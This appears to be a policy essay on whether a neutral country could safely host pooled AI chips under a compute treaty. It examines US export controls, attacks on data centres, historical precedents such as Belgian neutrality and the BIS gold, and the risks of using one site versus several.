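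A run of 10^26 operations is enough to train a leading AI model, at least for a developer that knows how. The best evidence is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

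In the same LessWrong exchange, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, and considered a figure of 3 × 10^26 operations for one of them. The hall would need about 87 days to perform that many, which would give other governments more time to respond.

As the computing requirement falls, the hall becomes more useful to whoever seizes it, but seizure also becomes less necessary. A government with 10,000 hidden chips at home could reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days without sending troops abroad. backslashN argues that this is bad for any agreement that relies on tracking chips. It is partly good for the host, since a government that wants to cheat may prefer a secret hall at home to a guarded one full of foreign inspectors.

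### What the seizer would still lack

Whoever seized the hall would have the chips for a leading model but would still need the training code, good data, people who had run something of this size before, and the methods that let Anthropic use so little computing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If a less skilled team needed five times as much computing for the same result, the 29 days would become almost five months.

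Most of a developer's computing goes to work other than the final training run, such as experiments and serving customers. A newcomer with 100,000 chips might therefore spend its first months on failed attempts that an established company made years ago. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, a month with the hall's 100,000 chips is worth about $170 million, less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. At that price, $10 billion would rent about 1.8 million H100s for the quarter.

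Whoever seized the hall could skip nearly all of this if it held a trained model whose weights they could read. Keeping finished models out of the hall, or encrypting them as Forethought proposes, would therefore reduce the temptation to seize it more than extra guards would.

The United States, whose companies run more than a million chips, would be unlikely to invade a neutral country for the 100,000 in the hall. Those chips would matter to it mainly if an agreement had switched off the rest. Even then, it could gain more by expelling the inspectors from its own data centres and turning the chips there back on.

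### American rules on who may have chips

The host's most immediate problem would be its dependence on the United States for chips. The United States has more control over AI chips than it had over the goods it withheld from Sweden and Switzerland during the Cold War, because American companies design nearly all of the best chips and US export controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology.

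In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted the world into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, let companies in 18 favoured places, including Sweden and Finland, buy the chips with few restrictions. Countries in the middle group, including Switzerland and Austria, faced a cap until the end of 2027 on the chips they could import under ordinary licences. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained under much stricter rules.

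Neutrality alone does not explain the sorting. Neutral Ireland was among the favoured 18, while NATO members Poland and Portugal were not. The Bureau said it had chosen places whose governments prevented the diversion of technology and where firms would use AI to advance "common national security and foreign policy interests" with the United States. If Switzerland hosted the chips and its government made a policy of meeting the second condition, it would have trouble persuading China that it was neutral.

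Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, said the American categories were "difficult to understand" and that his government first had to find out the reasons for them. The Swiss science-policy group CH++ estimated that the country's 20 largest companies alone could use up about 60 percent of the quota, Swissinfo reported. Any pooled chips counted under the same quota would therefore have left fewer for Swiss industry.

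The Bureau measures chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Figures quoted by Swissinfo imply that an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the American limits convert roughly into H100s as follows.

| American limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving Chinese companies without a licence (November 2026) | 12 million | 760 | More than 10 years |
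| Country cap for 2025–2027 (January 2025) | 790 million | 50,000 | 58 days |
| The same cap, doubled for a government that gave security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 29 days |
| An approved company in one country by 2027 (January 2025) | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 9 days |

A large hall in Switzerland would thus have needed either American approval of its operator or Swiss assurances to Washington. The Bureau would have asked the operator about its ties to the Chinese government and military, and the operator of a hall built to serve China could hardly have denied them. Chips that private companies only stored in a warehouse did not count toward the cap, but a hall owned by governments would not have qualified for this exemption.

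The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before the compliance deadline. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy toward China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips there with a case-by-case review. The Federal Register text limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

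### The rule of November 2026

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again. Until then, a Chinese company could rent American chips in another country fairly freely, because American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the change is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on shipping chips.

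The new rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers anywhere in the world now need an American licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That threshold equals only about 760 H100s. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the Bureau adds up the capacity of linked data centres, and the rule also applies if someone later starts using existing chips in this way. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

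A neutral hall serving both rivals would almost by definition fall under this rule. If the hall held 100,000 H100s and Chinese companies used half of them, their share would be about 66 times the threshold. The licence requirement appears to cover all controlled chips bound for the building, including those meant for other customers. Every replacement chip from abroad would be a new export.

A checking centre might stay below the threshold. Rerunning 1 percent of the work of a data centre with 10,000 H100s would keep about 100 chips busy, so the checking centre could do this for seven Chinese data centres of that size without passing it. This is another reason to think a neutral country could more realistically host a checking centre than a shared working hall.

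Washington would presumably license a hall it had agreed to in a treaty, but China would then depend on an American licence for its half. China could fill that half with Chinese-made chips, although the Bureau warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere might violate American export controls.

The owners could not rely on American policy staying the same either. In under two years it went from a worldwide quota system to no quota, then to easier sales to China, and then to licences for Chinese customers abroad. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects something in between. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, favoured strict enforcement. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole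 China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". A hall meant to last ten years would have to be able to operate under both approaches.

The law of neutrality could make the host's position harder in wartime. If China were a belligerent, a host that enforced a licence condition barring only Chinese users from the chips would break the Hague rule that a neutral's restrictions must apply equally to both sides. The United States would have to waive its controls for the hall before the chips arrived, in terms a later president could not easily withdraw.

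### Singapore between the two

Singapore shows how this can go wrong for a country that serves both sides. Its government says it will not choose between Washington and Beijing, though it does not claim neutrality in the Swiss sense and American warships use its naval base. Large American and Chinese technology companies have offices there. In 2025 it hosted a conference at which American, Chinese and other researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

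The November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American company in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean one. The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence rules or blacklisting.

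The American concern has some basis. Officials in Washington suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. But much of what they object to is normal for a neutral trading centre, which sells to whoever pays. Singapore's government was reviewing the US export controls the day after their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It has few good options, because it can't make the chips itself or buy equally good ones elsewhere.

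China has also asserted control over firms even after they move to Singapore. The AI company Manus, founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, moved its headquarters there in 2025. When the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese technology export rules.

The United States had not agreed that Singapore should serve Chinese AI companies, whereas a chip agreement would depend on US consent for the host to do so. Singapore's case is therefore a better guide to what would happen after an agreement started to fail. The United States could then treat the host's even-handedness as evasion and punish the whole country without touching the hall that houses the chips.

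### Drones against data centres

In early March 2026, during the first days of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon's cloud data centres in the Gulf. Amazon reported direct hits on two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a site in Bahrain from a drone that came down nearby. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates could not work normally, and the company advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

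The Iranian news agency Fars said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site to establish what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This suggests that Iran did not know what the computers were doing. Suspicion of military use was enough for it to attack, and no inspector was there to tell it otherwise. A country hosting AI chips would face the same danger if other states were unsure how the chips were being used.

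The strikes cost little compared with the damage they caused, and chips are more vulnerable to such attacks than ore or gold. Bombing an iron mine leaves the ore in the ground, and the Swiss National Bank could have dug its gold out of the rubble after a bombing.

The Gulf states are an imperfect parallel for a neutral host. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and American aircraft use a base in the Emirates. The data centres Iran attacked belonged to a large American company that also sells cloud services to the US military. Iran attacked many other places in the Gulf in the same weeks, so it may not have singled out the data centres. It also had no property in them, whereas China would have more reason to hesitate before bombing a data centre that held Chinese chips and inspectors.

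Distance would help protect a European host against Iran, but much less against the United States or China, whose missiles could easily reach it. The site would be better protected if an attacker would also destroy its own chips by striking it. This is a reason to mix the owners' chips in the same building, despite the legal advantages of separating them.

### When the host is the thief, and when an outsider is

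The strongest argument for the safety of chips is that someone can disable them or cut off their supply of parts, while stolen gold keeps its value. This argument applies quite differently to the host than to a great power.

Demolition charges controlled by the host would not stop the host from stealing the chips, and it could gain more from them than a great power would. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 class, and at the speeds assumed here it would need about nine months for a run of 10^26 operations. A hall of 100,000 chips would be more than nine times as large. Switzerland also has some people with the necessary skills, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in Zurich, though their employees might refuse to help.

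A cutoff of chip supplies is a serious threat to such a host, because the whole country needs imported chips. The United States could stop supplying Swiss banks, drug companies and universities as well as the hall. They would feel the effects within a few years, as their machines aged. A host might still steal an AI system if it thought the system would solve its problems within months, but that would be a reckless bet for a small trading country.

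The threat of cutting off replacement chips would deter an outside power that wanted to use the hall for years, but it would barely slow one that wanted to train a single model. If one chip in ten failed each year and none could be replaced, the hall would lose less than 1 percent of its chips during a 29-day training run and would still have 73 percent of them after three years.

It also works only against China. The United States would be hard to cut off from parts that its own companies design, even though a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them. China has the stronger motive to seek more chips, because American export controls limit its supply, but it has no army near Switzerland. The United States has forces nearby in Germany and Italy, but it already has the most chips. While these conditions last, an invasion by either country looks unlikely. American pressure over licences looks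 much more likely, and so does a Chinese attempt to break into the site's systems remotely or to destroy the site in a crisis.

Disabling the chips is fairer to both sides, if the method does not depend on the supplier. Cutting the electricity stops a run at once, but only while someone opposed to the thief controls the switch. Destroying the keys to an encrypted model is permanent but leaves the chips usable. Secure built-in locks, once they exist, could be better than either, but China would suspect any designed by an American company. The surest method is to let each owner's inspectors destroy the machines on site without the host's permission. The United States would have to accept that a few Chinese officials could destroy billions of dollars' worth of American chips because of a false alarm.

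## How well treaties and immunities have protected things placed in neutral states

The owners of pooled chips could write safeguards like these into an agreement with the host. Supporters think a good agreement can make up for a weak host, because a government under pressure can say the agreement leaves it no choice and ask the other signatories for help. Sceptics answer that governments keep such agreements only while it suits them. There is evidence for both views in what happened when small states, or institutions based in them, held other people's gold, bank records, money and uranium, or when the states were themselves protected by a guarantee.

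| Case | What was promised | Who pressed | What gave way | Who enforced the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 1839 | Neutrality under the guarantee of five great powers | Germany in 1914 | The country itself | Britain and its allies, after four years of war |
| Laos, 1962 | Neutrality and the withdrawal of foreign troops | North Vietnam and the United States | Almost everything | Nobody |
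| Bank for International Settlements, 1930 | Immunity of deposits from seizure | Germany in 1939 | Czechoslovak gold | Nobody |
| Swiss bank secrecy, 1934 | Punishment for bankers who revealed clients' names | United States, 2008–2013 | Client data | A Swiss court, briefly |
| Russian central bank reserves | Immunity of one state's property in another | Ukraine and several European governments | Access and earnings, but not the principal | Belgium, by resisting confiscation |
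| Uranium bank in Kazakhstan, 2015 | International ownership and free removal | Nobody so far | Nothing | Untested |

### Two guaranteed countries

In a guarantee treaty, outside powers promise to respect or defend a state's neutrality. The best known covered Belgium, which had broken away from the Netherlands in 1830. Treaties signed in London in 1839 made Belgium perpetually neutral, and Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the arrangement. Britain cared most because it did not want a strong navy based on the coast opposite its own.

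The guarantee of Belgium's neutrality held in 1870, when its neighbors France and Prussia went to war. Within weeks, Britain signed new treaties with both countries, promising to help one defend Belgium if the other invaded. This turned Britain's general duty under the old treaty into a specific threat, and neither country invaded.

On 2 August 1914 Germany demanded passage through Belgium for its army, offering to leave after the war and pay for any damage. Belgium refused, German troops crossed the border on 4 August, and Britain declared war that night. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to his parliament that the invasion broke international law. According to the British ambassador, he also complained that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper".

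Historians disagree about how much the 1839 treaty guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality mattered to Britain's decision to go to war in 1914. A few days before Germany invaded Belgium, the British cabinet had agreed that its response would be a matter of policy more than legal duty, and the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wanted to support France anyway. But the invasion won over most of the ministers who had opposed war. Luxembourg's case suggests that a guarantee depends on the guarantor's interest in enforcing it. The great powers had guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality in 1867, but British ministers soon explained that the promise was collective, so no power had to act unless the others did. Germany occupied Luxembourg two days before it invaded Belgium, and Britain did not go to war over it. The weaker wording gave Britain an excuse not to act, but Luxembourg also had no coast, which made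 it less important to British security.

Belgium regained its independence, but only after German forces had held nearly all of the country for four years. A chip owner could not wait that long, because whoever seized the hall of 100,000 chips described earlier could finish a leading training run in 29 days. A guarantee would therefore have to deter seizure, since it could not reverse one in time. Prussia had also been one of Belgium's five guarantors. The United States and China would be the obvious guarantors of a chip site, but they are also the two countries most likely to want to seize it.

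Laos had less protection, even though more countries guaranteed its neutrality. In July 1962, 13 governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and North Vietnam, promised in Geneva to respect its neutrality, withdraw their troops and not use its territory to interfere in other countries. They promised only to consult if anyone broke the agreement.

Inspectors from India, Canada and Poland were to watch the foreign troops leave Laos. They counted 666 Americans leaving but only about 40 North Vietnamese, although several thousand were in the country. The inspectors needed the Lao government's consent to investigate, and the communist forces kept them out of the areas those forces held. All three countries had to agree on any major finding, so Poland could block one against North Vietnam.

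North Vietnam kept moving soldiers and weapons through eastern Laos to South Vietnam. The United States armed a secret force of Hmong, an ethnic minority from the highlands, and dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Laos between 1964 and 1973. Both governments hid these operations partly because they had signed the agreement, which had much less effect on the operations themselves.

A chip agreement could avoid two of the flaws in the Laos agreement by letting inspectors enter any room without the host's consent and letting each owner publish its own findings without waiting for a unanimous report. The third flaw is harder to fix. Laos lay on North Vietnam's best route to the south, and neither side in that war was willing to lose it to keep a promise about neutrality.

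### Czechoslovak gold at the bank in Basel

Governments have usually found it easier to protect assets deposited in a country than to protect the country itself. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks, founded in 1930 to handle German reparations. Its charter makes the bank's own property and everything deposited with it immune from expropriation, seizure, confiscation and export bans, "in time of peace and in time of war". Switzerland granted the charter under a treaty with six other governments and promised not to change it without their consent.

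Three days after German troops entered Prague in March 1939, directors of the Czechoslovak central bank, under German threats, ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to Germany's Reichsbank. The BIS kept the gold at the Bank of England in London. Its managers found no legal reason to refuse an order from the account holder, so they made the transfer. Within about ten days the Reichsbank had disposed of the gold, most of it to the Belgian and Dutch central banks.

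The immunity did not help, because nobody had seized the gold, and it may even have made things worse. John Simon, the British finance minister, told parliament that, according to his legal advisers, the treaties protecting the BIS prevented the government from stopping the transfer. The Czechoslovak bank held almost 27 more tonnes at the Bank of England in its own name. The Bank of England did not carry out a second forced order covering that gold, and Britain soon froze Czechoslovak assets. The gold without special immunity was safer because Britain was free to protect it.

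The BIS did better in 1940. After the Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the BIS received orders to transfer their gold to the Soviet state bank. It did not comply, and it returned the gold after the three countries regained their independence in 1991. Its charter was the same as in 1939, but its managers had learned to ask whether the person giving an order was acting freely, and its board was less worried about offending Moscow than it had been about offending Berlin.

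The immunity of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has worked best against private creditors. In 2010 Switzerland's highest court stopped investment funds that held unpaid Argentine debt from seizing Argentina's deposits at the BIS. The immunity has given depositors less protection against the bank's own decisions. In March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services, which the charter did not prevent because no government had seized anything from the BIS.

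A country that placed chips in a pool would face the same danger as Czechoslovakia if a neighbour occupied it and its ministers signed an order to release the chips. The United States and China are unlikely to be occupied, but smaller members might be. The agreement would need to specify when the operator should disregard an owner's order, which the BIS charter did not do.

### Swiss bank secrecy and American prosecutors

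A Swiss law of 1934 made it a crime for bankers to reveal information about their clients. Switzerland kept the law through the Second World War and the Cold War, but in about five years the United States forced the disclosure of much of the information the law protected.

In 2008 American prosecutors were investigating UBS, the largest Swiss bank, for helping Americans hide money from the tax authorities. An indictment could have cut UBS off from dollar business, and the Swiss state had just rescued the bank in the financial crisis. In February 2009 the Swiss financial regulator ordered UBS to hand over the records of roughly 300 clients, without waiting for the courts to hear the clients' appeals. UBS also paid $780 million. The next day, the American government asked a court in Florida for the names behind another 52,000 accounts.

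The Swiss and US governments settled on 4,450 accounts, about 9 percent of the number the Americans wanted. In January 2010 a Swiss court blocked the arrangement because it went beyond the existing tax treaty. The Swiss government rewrote it as a new treaty, which parliament approved that June, so the legal protection held for about five months.

Prosecutors then turned to smaller banks. Wegelin, the oldest bank in Switzerland, had no branches abroad and seemed out of reach. But it had an account at a UBS branch in Connecticut for its dollar business, and American authorities seized $16 million from it in 2012. Wegelin pleaded guilty the following January and closed. In August 2013 the US Justice Department offered other Swiss banks a way to avoid prosecution, and about 80 of them paid a total of more than $1.3 billion and disclosed how they had handled American money.

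Switzerland had a weaker case than a chip host would have, since its banks had helped Americans break American law. Swiss negotiators also reduced the demand by more than 90 percent. But the United States applied pressure through the banks, and the Swiss government helped them comply because it could not risk losing the largest one. A company that operated a chip hall and also did business in the United States could face the same kind of pressure, even if the host government had promised China never to interfere.

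Parliament could override bank secrecy with a new treaty because the secrecy was only Swiss law, but it could not lawfully have changed the BIS charter without the consent of the other governments. A chip owner should therefore want its protection in a treaty that nobody can amend without the owner's agreement.

### Russian reserves in Belgium and Switzerland

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments blocked about €300 billion of Russian assets. More than €180 billion of that was at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, according to The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year*. Belgium, a NATO member, is not neutral, but it is a useful comparison because it held much more of the money than Switzerland did.

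Switzerland banned all transactions with the Russian central bank's reserves on 25 March 2022. *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland*, a statement from SECO, the government office in charge of sanctions, calls these reserves "immobilised" and uses "frozen" for the property of sanctioned people and companies. The reserves were worth 7.45 billion francs in the spring of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Frozen Russian Asset Tally Jumps to $8.4 Billion*. BlackSeaNews' *Обсяг заморожених у Швейцарії російських активів зріс* reported that they had fallen to 6.8 billion by November 2026. They fell because the currencies in which Russia held them had lost value; Switzerland had not released any of the money.

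Switzerland has also frozen private Russian assets worth 8.5 billion francs. The freeze now covers about 2,790 people and organisations, up from 367 when it began. An owner whose chips were not frozen in the first week of a crisis could therefore still have them frozen later.

Euroclear had €202 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet in June 2026, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). By the end of September the figure was €204 billion, out of a total of €244 billion, according to *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. The Swiss holdings were worth about €7 billion, or 3.5 percent as much.

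Russia still owns the principal but cannot use it, and others have taken most of the earnings. Euroclear reinvests the blocked cash and earned €6.9 billion from it in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Since 2024 the EU has collected about €8 billion of this to support Ukraine. Belgium also taxes the part that Euroclear keeps, and those taxes came to €270 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark*.

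Late in 2025, several European governments proposed going further and lending the reserves themselves to Ukraine, which would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected that it would carry most of the risk if Russia retaliated or won in court, and that other countries would not promise to share the cost. The EU borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead, according to The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026). It had meanwhile made the ban on returning the reserves open-ended, so no single member could end it by refusing to renew it.

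In August 2026, four countries renewed the push to use the Russian assets, and Belgium objected again (Euronews, *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets*, 2026). In November, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that transferring about €185 billion could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). On 3 December, the EU was still divided and Belgium was still resisting, according to Фенин's *Вести счеты* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

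International law generally protects a foreign central bank's property from the courts of other countries, and Belgium has relied on such legal objections. Belgium also had strong financial reasons to resist. Euroclear holds more than €45 trillion for its clients. The Russian assets are less than half of 1 percent of that, and Euroclear might put the rest at risk if it frightened its other clients. Russia could also retaliate. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank more than $250 billion in damages, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). The EU does not recognise the judgment, but Russia also holds Western investors' money in special accounts that only a government commission can unlock.

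Switzerland has faced less pressure because it holds far fewer Russian assets. Infox.ru's *Швейцария заявила об отсутствии оснований для изъятия российских активов* (2026) reports that a SECO spokesman said in August 2026 that Swiss law gave no basis for confiscating the Russian central bank's assets or lawfully acquired private assets.

Defenders of neutrality are therefore partly right that a custodian will protect its reputation. Belgium has held out against its own allies for over a year on behalf of a country it regards as an aggressor. But both Belgium and Switzerland cut off Russia's access to its assets within weeks of the invasion. Losing access would hurt a chip owner more than it hurt Russia, because blocked euros lose value only to inflation, while a chip left idle from 2022 to the end of 2026 would have lost most of its useful life. If the host kept the chips running and sold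 the computing time, as Euroclear reinvests the blocked cash, the owner would keep legal title but lose nearly everything else.

### Uranium in Kazakhstan

The closest existing model for a chip site is a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations system, keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A country that loses its fuel supply for political reasons can buy from this stock if it meets the agency's conditions. The stock is meant to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

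The IAEA signed the host agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015 and received the uranium in 2019. The agency owns the material and decides who gets it, while a Kazakh company guards it under Kazakh safety rules. Germany obtained the Czechoslovak gold by pressuring its owner into ordering its release. Nobody can do the same with the uranium, because no government that might want it owns it.

The IAEA also made separate transit agreements with Russia and China so that it could ship the uranium out of Kazakhstan, which has no access to the open sea. Switzerland and Austria are landlocked too, and are surrounded by countries that are in the EU or closely tied to it. A Swiss promise to let China remove its chips would be of little use if the EU closed its roads and airspace to the shipment, as it closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in 2022.

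Kazakhstan is not neutral. It belongs to a Russian-led military alliance whose troops entered the country in January 2022 to help the government put down unrest. They left within two weeks, and nobody touched the uranium. This is weak evidence that the agreement protected it, because nobody had much reason to take it. Russia has far more enriched uranium of its own, the stock would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, and the whole project cost donors about $150 million. The pooled chips could cost 20 times as much, and both rivals might badly want them.

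### What a chip agreement could borrow

The BIS charter is a good starting point for the site's immunity, since it applies in wartime and protects against export bans as well as seizure. The parties would also have to explicitly exempt the site from sanctions, because Russia's experience suggests that governments will otherwise argue that blocking property is different from taking it. And they would have to bind the operator as well as the host, so that a company could not voluntarily do what the state had promised not to do.

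Under joint custody, nobody could remove or restart a chip without the consent of both rivals and the operator. This would protect an owner whose government had signed under threat. But one rival could trap the other's chips by always withholding consent. The treaty could therefore require that, if the agreement ended, the chips be returned truckload for truckload, so that neither side got its chips back first.

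Joint custody sets rules for who may give an order, but a host with armed police could ignore those rules. An agreed way of disabling the chips would protect against that. Defending Belgium required Britain to go to war, and it might have chosen not to, whereas an inspector can cut the power or destroy the machines without an army or a vote in parliament. The treaty should make this lawful in advance and set money aside for the damage, or an inspector might hesitate.

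The host would also want protection from losses. Belgium resisted partly because other countries would not share its losses. A neutral host that refused an American demand might lose export markets or access to dollars, and it would be more likely to refuse if the other parties had promised to compensate it. China and the United States could hardly insure the host against each other without each paying for resistance to itself, so the money would have to come from other members of the agreement.

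### A legal claim and a switch

A government may have a good legal claim over a data centre and still be unable to control it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country hosting a data centre has a claim based on location, while the country where the operating company is headquartered has one based on the company's nationality. Whether either country can act on its claim depends on its power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

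Their data, collected until autumn 2024, cover 775 projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value of those with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5 percent by value. These are rough estimates, because the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, and China publishes little about its own. They still suggest that a host would find it hard to avoid an American company, since companies from the host country operated only 11 percent by value.

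If an American company ran a data center for the pooled chips in Switzerland, the Swiss government could send police to the site, but the US government could order the company's engineers to change the passwords from Seattle. If the company feared American prosecutors more than Swiss ones, as Swiss banks did, the United States would have more control over the chips than Switzerland. China could object in a Swiss court and perhaps win, but the work would be finished by then.

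Hiring a Swiss company would remove the American claim based on nationality but leave others. The company would still depend on American chips, and probably on American software. Having no American branch did not protect Wegelin. The owners would do better to ask who could operate each part of the site alone, starting with the electricity, locks, administrator accounts and software updates. If a single government or company could operate a part alone, the treaty protects the others only as long as that party chooses to comply.

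### Three sites instead of one

The owners could also spread the chips over several hosts. Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of seizure over the life of the agreement. With one site, the owners have a 10 percent chance of losing everything. With three equal sites whose fates are independent, the chance of losing all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

But with three sites there are three chances for something to go wrong. The chance of losing at least one, and so at least a third of the chips, is

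1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271, or about 27 percent

The expected loss is 10 percent of the chips whether or not they are spread out. Spreading them makes a total loss rare but a partial loss more common.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm someone could do with a third of the chips. Three sites are clearly better if the owners mainly want to avoid losing expensive property, but may be worse if they want to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI system. A third of the 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24-operation limit in the MIRI draft treaty in about 21 hours and reach 10^26 operations in about 87 days. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would make a third of the chips as useful next year as all of them are today.

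The calculation also assumes that the sites fail independently, but sites in countries under the same pressure do not. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden all buy American chips, sell much of what they make to the EU and apply EU sanctions, so a crisis that made one of them give in would push the others to do the same. The three Baltic states each had a separate treaty with Moscow, yet they fell together in 1940.

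To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a severe crisis between the United States and China. In a crisis each host gives way with a probability of 82 percent, and otherwise with a probability of 2 percent. Each host's overall risk is still 10 percent, because 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.1. The chance of losing all three sites becomes

0.1 × 0.82³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 percent

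| | One site | Three independent sites | Three sites under the same pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least a third of the chips | 10% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| Chance of losing at least two-thirds | 10% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| Chance of losing all of them | 10% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| Expected share lost | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A total loss is now 55 times as likely as with independent sites. The 82 and 2 percent are invented, but the effect is similar with any numbers that represent a crisis endangering every host at once. The owners would then pay for three buildings and three sets of guards, and their risk of a total loss would still be more than half what it was with one site.

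The rivals could look for hosts that depend on different powers, such as one in Europe, one in Southeast Asia and one in Central Asia. American threats might work on the first and Chinese or Russian threats on the third, so both would be less likely to give in during the same crisis. But each host would be easier for one rival to win over than a well-chosen neutral would be. The arrangement would depend much less on neutrality than on each rival having chips within the other's reach.

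### Leaving the chips at home

Under the MIRI draft, most chips would stay in their owners' countries. The agreement would therefore not depend on a host country, but an owner could end the inspections whenever it liked. North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA inspectors monitoring its nuclear programme at the end of 2002, restarted its reactor within about two months and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments did not stop it, though they had nearly four years to respond.

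With chips, they would have much less time. A country with a million H100s on its own soil could expel the inspectors and reach 10^26 operations in about three days at the speeds used above. If the chips were stored in a neutral country instead, the owner's government would first have to get them back and install them, which would take months. That delay is the main thing a neutral site could add, provided the host could hold out for those months.

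Home storage has the advantage that one side's cheating does not deprive the other of its chips. If the United States threw out Chinese inspectors, China could restart its own chips the same day, and that prospect might deter Washington from cheating. If both had put their chips in one Swiss hall and the United States took them all, China would have nothing to restart. Inspection at home is therefore easier to break, but a breach at a shared site would leave the victim worse off.

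Both arrangements leave the chips in existence, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge shortens the time a government would need to break out of the agreement. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties scrapped both the chips and the factories that make them. They still prefer to keep the chips, because people could go on using today's AI systems and because they expect few governments to agree to destroy their chips.
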